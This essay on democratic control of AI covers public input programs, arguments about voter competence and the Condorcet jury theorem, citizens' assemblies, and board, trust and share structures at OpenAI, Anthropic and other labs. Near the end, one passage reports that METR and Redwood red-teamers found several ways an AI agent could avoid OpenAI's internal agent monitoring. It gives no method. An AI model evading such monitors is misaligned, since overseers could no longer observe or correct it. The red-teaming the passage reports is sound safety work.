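OpenAI came closest to the next level on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. At that level, the public's rules take effect unless the company overrides them through a procedure it has set beforehand. OpenAI published its refusals and its reasons, so outsiders could see where it had overruled people. But it had not promised when it would do so, and a proposal that its reviewers ignored would have lapsed rather than taken effect.

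Moving up a level wouldn't require a new voting method. Anthropic could have announced in 2023 that any principle scoring above 0.723 would go into Claude's constitution within six months unless the board voted against it and explained why. Anthropic could still have blocked a dangerous principle, but it could no longer have kept one out by doing nothing.

### Is this market research?

Lovely calls such exercises "market research", and some of what the organisers have said supports this. In OpenAI's April 2024 talk *Collective Alignment*, the product manager Teddy Lee listed reasons for the company to involve the public. Models that suit local cultures would sell better, which he called "a great business opportunity", and models that behave as people want would be less likely to provoke legislators into "more severe action". Meta's 2025 forum asked where users "see the most value in AI agents".

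But Lee's first reason was that he didn't "think you can trust any single small group of people" to always choose best for the rest of humanity. Critics say AI developers believe nearly the opposite, and Lee's job was to act on his view. He can't speak for OpenAI's executives, though, and the process his team later ran left the final decision to a small group inside the company.

The organisers also have answers to Lovely. OpenAI described its grants as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, so it didn't present them as a way of settling who should control AI. Huang and colleagues similarly concede that their method doesn't cover how companies are governed and could distract people from that subject. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* defends the forums on the principle that people affected by a policy have a right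 to comment on it and to understand the reasons for it. A company can respect that right without giving up any power, provided it explains its policies.

Companies doing market research usually survey their customers and keep the results to themselves. Anthropic instead recruited a cross-section of adults, whether or not they used Claude. Both Anthropic and OpenAI published their data, so researchers can check the companies' conclusions.

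These differences make the exercises more honest, but the companies could still ignore the answers, which is Lovely's main complaint. Groves and colleagues point to research on "participation washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make itself look good, and OpenAI's grant announcement listed it as a danger. The best evidence against that charge would be a company giving up something significant because the public had asked it to. The known changes are a principle about disability rights, clearer wording on political content and a mute tool. All three were probably worth making, but none would have required the company to give up much.

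## Can ordinary people make good decisions about powerful AI?

AI companies could defend keeping the final decision by arguing that the public might decide wrongly. If ordinary people know too little to make decisions about powerful AI, giving them binding power would be dangerous, and they should get little more than consultation. Philosophers debated whether voters know enough long before language models existed, and some have made the case against wide participation more carefully than AI developers have.

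### A right to competent rulers

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) argues that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision that someone made incompetently. Brennan derives this "competence principle" from cases like that of a jury that pays no attention during a trial and convicts the defendant anyway. Hardly anyone thinks a government should enforce that verdict, even if the defendant happens to be guilty. Voters choose the people who command the police and the army, so Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate as the defendant has against the jury.

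Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, blames voters' ignorance on incentives rather than stupidity. He says in the Los Angeles Times (2016) that people would study economics if passing an exam earned them $10 million, but wouldn't bother for a 1 in 100 million chance of the same prize. Voting is like the second offer because one vote almost never changes the result. He proposes epistocracy, in which people who know more have more voting power. For example, everyone might get one vote, and anyone who passed the US citizenship exam might get extra votes.

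David Estlund, another philosopher, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the idea that expertise alone entitles someone to power over others (Econlib, 2011). Your doctor may know what you should eat, but that doesn't give them the right to make you eat it. Brennan can accept this because he claims only that competence is necessary for holding power, not that it is sufficient. *Finding the Epistocrats* objects that epistocracy can't be put into practice because nobody can identify the politically competent. AI makes that problem worse because many of the people who know most about the strongest models work for the companies that sell them. A test of technical knowledge would therefore give extra votes to people with a financial stake in the result.

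Brennan offers little support to developers who want to keep control among a few, because he wants power to stay widespread and thinks concentrating it invites abuse. His principle covers decisions backed by force, which companies don't normally use. But one of his reasons for it, that exposing people to undue risk is unjust, applies to companies too. Nobody is competent to build a superintelligence if no one yet knows how to keep it under control.

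One of Brennan's versions of epistocracy also looks a lot like a citizens' assembly. In his "enfranchisement lottery", only 10,000 randomly chosen people could vote, and only after completing an exercise to make them more competent. Someone whose only objection is that the public is ignorant could accept such a system.

### Better regulators instead of more meetings

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, has a different target. He opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, and gives five reasons:

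- **Weak grounds.** Wider participation doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy. An app that sorts holiday photos, for instance, doesn't rule anyone.
- **Redundancy.** It overlaps with existing ways of governing, such as legislatures and courts.
- **Cost.** Participation takes a lot of resources, which itself leads to injustice. A retired lawyer can attend four workshops more easily than a nurse on night shifts.
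- **Moral blind spots.** It creates moral problems of its own, including things that the public overlooks.
- **The wrong remedy.** It doesn't fix the injustices that lead people to call for it. If software rejects job applicants because of their race, they probably need someone to enforce the law against discrimination more than they need a seat on a panel.

Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. That would give the public more power through its officials, so his paper does not defend letting companies decide. His objections are also much weaker when the decision is whether to build superintelligence. A project that might kill everyone plainly needs some justification to the people it endangers, and asking them about one decision would take far less effort than asking them about thousands of products.

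In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, so they and the sceptics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

### Decisions that are urgent or secret

The need for speed and secrecy is a good objection to asking citizens to manage an AI emergency, but it doesn't apply to most of the decisions people want the public to make. A panel of citizens usually needs days or months, while an AI system that breaks into other companies' computers may have to be stopped within minutes. The people stopping it may also need information that would help an attacker.

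*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates four tasks. It would have specialists diagnose a technical failure. Citizens would say beforehand what society values and how much risk it will accept, set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to those limits. Suppose an assembly decided in March that officials could shut down an AI company's data centres for up to a week without a court order. If an emergency arose in July, they could act within an hour, on terms the public had already set.

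Secrecy is a harder problem. Citizens can decide how much risk of an engineered epidemic is acceptable without learning how to make one. But someone has to tell them how large the risk is, and if the evidence is confidential, they have to take that person's word for it. Courts sometimes swear jurors to secrecy, and an assembly could do the same with its members, but the rest of the public would then have to trust a decision based on evidence it couldn't examine.

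The time pressure is also partly a choice. *AI governance*, a page by DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that deliberation may be "an intentional way to slow things down just enough" to reach legitimate and safe decisions. Deliberation would help in this way only if developers waited for its result.

### How a crowd can beat the experts

Hélène Landemore, the Yale political theorist who wants an assembly to set the pace of AI, thinks ordinary people can improve decisions as well as consent to them. In her book *Democratic Reason*, she argues that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of its cleverest members. She relies partly on a simulation by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers with different search methods looked for the highest point on an irregular landscape. Ten solvers picked at random tended to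 do better together than the ten best individuals. The best solvers used similar methods and got stuck in the same places, while someone in the random group could usually find a higher point when the others got stuck.

This model works only if everyone wants the same thing, has some ability, and recognises a better answer when somebody finds it. The last condition is doubtful for AI safety, where even specialists disagree about whether a proposed method works. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem behind the model has little mathematical content and can't support conclusions about real groups.

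The older argument for crowds is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of n members has a probability p of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. If n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

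C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. With three people who are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. A majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time, a little more often than any one of them alone, and larger groups gain much more.

| Group | Each member is right | The majority is right |
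|---|---|---|
| 9 experts | 70% | 90% |
| 101 citizens | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 citizens | 55% | 99.9% |
| 101 citizens | 45% | 16% |
| 1,001 citizens | 45% | Less than 0.1% |

A majority vote among a hundred citizens who are each barely better than a coin toss is less likely to be right than a vote among nine good experts, but a vote among a thousand such citizens is much more likely to be right. If each citizen is right only 45 percent of the time, though, the majority of a thousand is almost certain to be wrong, and adding more people makes an error even more likely.

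Masley gives a possible example of a mistake that asking more people wouldn't correct. More Americans have a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, who led the slave-owning Confederacy in the Civil War, and Masley suspects that some of them confuse him with Thomas Jefferson.

The result is also sensitive to small differences that nobody can measure. If each of the 1,001 citizens is right 51 percent of the time instead of 55, their majority is right only about 74 percent of the time, well below the figure for the nine experts. The theorem also applies to experts, as Steingrüber and Baum point out. A majority of 101 experts, each right 70 percent of the time, would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent.

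They wouldn't be. Suppose that on half of all questions everybody simply repeats the same source, which is right as often as they would be themselves, and that on the other half they judge independently. The 1,001 citizens at 55 percent then reach the right answer about 77 percent of the time instead of 99.9. The nine experts fall from 90 to about 80 percent. Most of the crowd's advantage came from independence, so it loses far more when people copy one another. (Shared mistakes limit votes among AI executives in the same way, as with the unilateralist's curse.)

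### Which questions about AI suit a crowd

People often have independent evidence about the AI they encounter. A thousand patients who have used a hospital's chatbot each know from their own experience whether they understood its advice. Both of Condorcet's conditions are at least plausible in such cases.

They are much less plausible for a question such as whether a new model will stay under human control. Most citizens would rely on the same few news reports and famous scientists. Nobody knows whether they would be right more than half the time, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to check their judgments against. Experts have both problems too, since they have read the same papers and often worked for the same companies, and their judgments can't be checked against past cases either.

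Deliberation teaches people about AI, which should make each of them more likely to be right, but if they all learn from the same briefing, they will also share its mistakes. Who chooses the speakers for a citizens' assembly may therefore matter more than whether it has a hundred members or a thousand.

Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer, and how much risk to accept for cheaper medicine may be one of these. Steingrüber and Baum notice a tension. People often defend democratic control of an AI's values by saying that nobody knows the truth about morality, but the theorem only works if there is a truth for voters to find. A supporter can't easily use both arguments about the same question.

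They suggest dividing the work between the public and experts. For example, the public could list the considerations that matter to them, and experts could add any that were missing. When deciding how fast to develop AI, specialists might estimate the danger of each option and citizens might decide which danger to accept. Citizens would still need some way to tell when specialists were slanting their estimates, which is a good reason to let them question experts who disagree with each other.

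### What people decide after learning about AI

Ordinary polls are a poor test of public judgement because most people answer them without having thought about the subject for long. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded American polls from 2026. The share who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 percent. This was a majority in every poll, but the 22-point range makes the results a weak basis for policy.

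Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University who also led the 2019 survey of AI researchers, and her team held the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, which brought together 40 randomly chosen adults from 21 states for eight days of video meetings. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes it as the first national public assembly on AI governance in the United States. Eight computer scientists and ethicists testified about how AI works, how governments regulate it, and systems that use people's search histories, health records, faces or administrative data.

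The members weighed benefits against risks in each area. For instance, they saw that AI could help doctors with diagnosis, but worried about errors and discrimination. They held users responsible for misusing AI, but a larger share thought developers and the organisations deploying it should answer for harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than technology companies, to decide who was at fault. They also agreed that violating someone's rights is a serious harm even when the AI's output is "technically correct". They needed no expertise in machine learning to draw this distinction, which an engineer could easily miss.

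By the end, nearly all the assembly's members said they knew enough to explain what AI is and does. But they were judging their own knowledge, and Zhang gives no test scores or before-and-after opinions to show how much the eight days changed what they knew or thought. Meta's 2023 forum had other faults, but it did have a control group. The assembly's conclusions were sensible but broad, and a regulator would still have had to work out most of the details. The assembly also dealt with existing uses of AI, such as face recognition, which are much easier to decide on than systems no one has seen.

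A larger experiment tested whether AI could help people agree. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher of public debate, and described it in *Science* in 2024. It worked in stages:

1. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a question about British politics.
2. A language model drafted many possible statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the ones likely to do best.
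3. The members ranked the leading statements and criticised the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, and the members chose again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In the direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

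The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so a skilled facilitator might have done better than the AI mediator. The experiment also measured agreement, not accuracy. The system looks for wording that people will endorse and doesn't check whether it is true, so a group that began with a shared mistake could end up stating it more clearly. Google DeepMind trained the mediator, so somebody else would need to inspect it before it was used to settle what Google may do with AI.

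In each round of the Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project began in 2024, about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online, write answers of their own and vote on other people's. Repeating the exercise every few months can show how opinion shifts as AI changes, which a single assembly can't. Participants tended to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Unlike assembly members, though, they don't spend days hearing evidence, and people who take online surveys may well be keener on technology than the general public. The dialogues are therefore better evidence of what people think now than of how well they would decide after study.

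More recent assemblies have shown that ordinary people can handle long and complicated agendas, though on other subjects. A European Union panel on democratic resilience finished in November 2026 after three months. It had about 150 members, and its recommendations will inform the European Commission's work, according to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes how 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district discussed climate policy while an AI system sorted other citizens' comments to show them which views were widely shared.

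This evidence shows that people can discuss AI intelligently, but not that they would make the right decisions about superintelligence. A better test would give randomly chosen citizens, AI researchers and company executives the same briefing and ask all three groups to forecast results that will be known within a year, such as how a new model will do on a safety test. If the citizens did nearly as well as the others, it would be much harder to say that they know too little.

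### A world assembly on the pace of AI

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (June 2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang recommended assemblies chosen by lot. In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, published a plan that applies the idea to one decision, how fast to develop the most powerful AI.

The heads of several leading AI companies say they want to slow down but are afraid to do it alone, and the governments in Washington and Beijing have the same fear about each other. Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a "stag hunt", after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what many people would call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but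 any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, and leave only if they fear that someone else will.

Some invented payoffs show why the difference matters.

| A company's choice | Everyone else slows down | Someone else races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks there is a probability q that everyone else will slow down, slowing down is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so slowing down is better when q is above two thirds. A company with four rivals would still race if it were 90 percent sure that each would slow down and thought they decided independently, because it would be only 66 percent sure of all four (0.9⁴). If it were 95 percent sure of each, it would slow down without being forced to.

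Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need assurance, which requires both verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Embedded evaluators could verify whether a company is keeping to its pace. But rival companies, and especially rival governments, have little reason to trust evaluators the company brought in to judge it by its own thresholds. Landemore and Tang want the world assembly to be the witness because neither companies nor governments would control it.

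Their analysis depends on the payoffs. If the 3 in the table were a 5, racing alone would be worth more than a shared slowdown, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, which assurance can't solve. Hendrix quotes President Trump saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which is what someone who believed racing alone was worth more would say. A credible witness wouldn't be enough for such a person, though an assembly might persuade them that racing is more dangerous than it looks.

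Choosing the members would also be difficult. If organisers drew 1,000 people in proportion to each country's population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. The two governments with the most power over AI might not accept the authority of an assembly in which their citizens together held about a fifth of the seats. Members from authoritarian countries might fear punishment for what they said. Ordinary citizens also couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, so the assembly would depend on evaluators to give it reliable reports.

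Then there is the timing. In Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*'s August 2026 version of a global process, she accepts that there may not be time to start with assemblies and proposes three tiers:

1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and AI models draft a statement from the replies.
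2. People discuss and correct the draft in online groups with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly that can approve, change or replace the text.

If time runs out, the world would at least have the draft. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's grant programme, acknowledges weaknesses in the process. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and she cites an *Economist* investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any surveyed country. Companies would also be running a consultation about their own power, so she wants the United Nations to convene the last stage.

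The UN has some of the institutions this would need. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation part of this kind of international process. But the result of Landemore's three tiers would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can't enforce and which gained its influence over decades, much longer than the year or two by which Amodei hopes to slow AI.

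Holding the assembly early also carries a risk. *World Citizen Assembly about AI*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s that might have decided air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Politicians might then have quoted that verdict for years. An assembly on AI would need the power to meet again and change its mind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related criticism of temporary panels, arguing that researchers should pay more attention to the lasting groups through which citizens shape politics. Unlike a temporary assembly, a party or a union still exists when the government ignores its advice.

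### Permission to build it

*Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) gives a reason to ask the public even if experts would choose better. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They argue that AGI would transform everyone's economy and politics, that its arrival is a choice, and that citizens of a democracy should make such choices together as equals rather than leave them to a company's board. They want a "democratic greenlight" as well as safeguards, and they cite human cloning to show that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose.

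The case for giving the public a say over powerful AI doesn't depend on voters being wise. A surgeon who is right that you need an operation still has to ask you first. Lazar and Pascal reject rule by AGI even if it were efficient and impartial, so they evidently don't think good results are enough. Superintelligence would affect people even more than AGI, so the case for asking them is stronger.

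They also fear that people would gradually hand over power to an AGI that governed well, so a vote for AGI could be one of the last votes that mattered.

A defender of the companies can reply that in a free society people don't need permission for what the law allows. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet. Elected legislatures can forbid superintelligence at any time, and if they haven't, the companies already have all the authorisation a democracy normally gives. Himmelreich's point about redundancy supports this reply, since a special vote would duplicate parliament's job.

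That is a strong reply for most technologies, but democracies already treat some dangers differently. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and a power company needs a licence before it starts a nuclear reactor. Neither can go ahead just because the legislature hasn't objected. The case for requiring approval first is stronger for superintelligence than for drugs or reactors, because the harm could reach everybody and be permanent. Even Masley wants citizens to have control over risks of this size.

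The harder problem for Lazar and Pascal is whose permission counts. If Americans voted for superintelligence, Kenyans would bear the risk without having voted. If all of humanity has to agree, somebody must first decide how to count the votes, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that no vote can justify the rules it depends on. No existing body could give humanity's permission, so requiring it would amount to a ban for now, and people the technology might have saved would die in the meantime. Lazar and Pascal could answer that going ahead without asking also decides for everyone, and that it is much easier to lift a ban than to take back a superintelligence.

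## Who holds power inside the AI companies?

No electorate has given the AI companies permission to build superintelligence, so for now their directors and executives decide how far to go. The legal documents that divide power among these people show whom they trust more reliably than interviews do, because courts can enforce the documents. Five things matter at each company: who appoints the board, who can dismiss the leader, who can stop a release, who can get inside information, and whether anyone outside the company can trigger any of these actions.

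### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The best-known attempt by a board to overrule the leader of a frontier AI company was at OpenAI in November 2023. At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Ilya Sutskever, had told Altman in 2017 that he had been unable to fully trust Altman's judgement.

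OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but he returned within four days. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the directors who had removed Altman left.

People still disagree about why the board acted. Fortune writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an independent review that attributed the board's action to a breakdown in trust instead. If the review is right, the episode did not directly test whether a board could stop a dangerous model.

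The employee revolt after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman shows a difficulty that a board acting for the public would face. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they can't make engineers work for the replacement. OpenAI's directors had a stated duty to humanity, but the public had no way to support them. The revolt doesn't prove that employees trusted Altman's judgement, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

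### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This is one of the clearest powers to stop a release at any frontier AI company. But unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards.

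Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two directors are partly insulated from that temptation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

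OpenAI didn't adopt these rules entirely by choice. The foundation's control over directors and the committee's power to halt releases are both in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, who could have opposed the restructuring. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as one, so an elected official had a say in how it divided power. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general had the same authority over it.

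### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and designed a different check on themselves, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by the outside lawyers who helped draft the trust, traces the idea to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. The trust is meant to help the directors of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, balance profit against its public purpose when their decisions could, in Anthropic's words, "reach far beyond Anthropic".

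The trust has five seats. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, four of the seats had occupants:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
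- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

The trustees' power comes from a special share that lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. But the company must warn them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trustees could then ask the directors they elected to block the transfer.

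It is less certain that the trustees would recognise a dangerous decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for the listing, puts AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four is best known for work on it. They would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

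### Seven founders and one share

The listing gave seven of the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. They hold these votes through a company they own, which has a single "Class F" share. The seven are Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei.

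Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each, but those shares together never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. The founders can therefore defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supports it. The filing warns buyers that they generally can't affect any result "regardless of how they vote". Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $94 billion.

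The founders vote as a bloc, and a majority of them decides how. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can therefore direct the majority vote. If they can't form a majority, for example because one has left and the other six are evenly split, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. Ordinary shareholders would then decide the matter, which is the only case where they have real influence.

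The trust can freely fill three of the board's seven seats and the founders can fill three, but Anthropic's employees may decide who gets the seventh. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), drawing on a report by the news site TechCrunch, explains that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and put the matter to a vote of the employees.

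Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on the board's nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but Reuters reports in *Who controls powerful AI?* that Anthropic is using an exemption. If the trustees wanted a board that would replace her brother as chief executive, and the designated director disagreed, her committee could send the question to the employees. They may side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's employees did when its board fired Sam Altman in 2023. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

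It is also unclear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that management leave this decision to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In practice, the executives would probably decide unless the directors objected.

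### How the founders' control ends

The Anthropic founders' majority has no fixed end date. It ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their joint company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Reuters reports in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) that a founder loses membership by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. It also says the count includes the founders' successors, so the arrangement could outlast the founders.

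Anthropic's seven founders could give away most of their shares and still control the majority of votes. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged 80 percent of those shares to charity, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2 percent. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away as much as 98 percent and keep a say over the controlling vote.

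Their power also becomes more concentrated as people leave. With seven members it takes four to direct the vote, but with three members it would take only two.

Once the founders' share lapses, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will then divide into three groups with overlapping three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some of the directors in any year. The trust's own share has no expiry date, although the parties could agree to amend the arrangement. The trustees would therefore gain the most from the founders' departure.

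### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no board with comparable powers. When its founders sold it to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board, and later spent years negotiating for more legal independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet decides what DeepMind releases, even if Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, argues for international supervision of AI.

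Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes through the same kind of share. The board could legally dismiss him, but he could then replace the board. He recently promised that independent directors will approve the criteria for releasing models, but they hold their seats with his consent. In 2020 Meta set up an Oversight Board of outsiders and promised to follow its rulings on whether individual posts should stay up, but it has made no such promise about which AI models to build.

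Elon Musk's xAI gives outsiders the least say. It began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026, and SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power with Musk, according to Reuters. In 2017, Musk had expected his initial control of OpenAI to shrink as its board grew.

| Company | Who appoints the board | Who can dismiss the leader | Who can stop a release | Who can see inside | Which outsiders can act |
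|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors and the founders' share decides the other three | The board | Executives or the board, with no explicit rule about which | Six embedded evaluators from METR | Larger shareholders, who can sue over the public purpose |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, or the foundation by replacing that board | Altman or his delegate, and the foundation's safety committee | Four outside assessors, within agreed limits | California's attorney general, who can enforce the 2025 conditions |
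| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes | Alphabet's management | Google's management | Staff, and testers Google invites | None with a special role |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | The board in law, only Zuckerberg in practice | Zuckerberg, under criteria that independent directors approve | Staff, and testers Meta invites | None with a special role |
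| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Musk in practice | Musk | Staff, and testers xAI invites | None with a special role |

The last column covers only the powers that come from how each company is set up. Ordinary laws also apply to all five companies, and some states are beginning to require audits.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September plan would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

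OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access, but not the same authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can only report what it finds, and it is there because Anthropic invited it.

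Even so, reporting can have an effect. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the estimate, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, although it said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

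In the same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up progress would make the race worse. But readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence, and METR has to rely on Anthropic's judgment of what would help its rivals.

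Access also helped at OpenAI, even before the November agreements. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

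Evaluators like these address one obstacle to public control, the lack of outside knowledge about what happens inside the companies. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could use their reports. But the evaluators answer to their own organisations, and members of the public cannot order them to investigate anything.

### A shield from investors

The main defence of these structures is that investors would otherwise push for profit at the expense of safety. Anthropic took in about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so delaying a major model by three months could cost it billions. Shareholders who could replace the directors might not accept that. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that it may make decisions that hurt its financial performance. As examples of restraint, it cites limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity work, and choosing not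 to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

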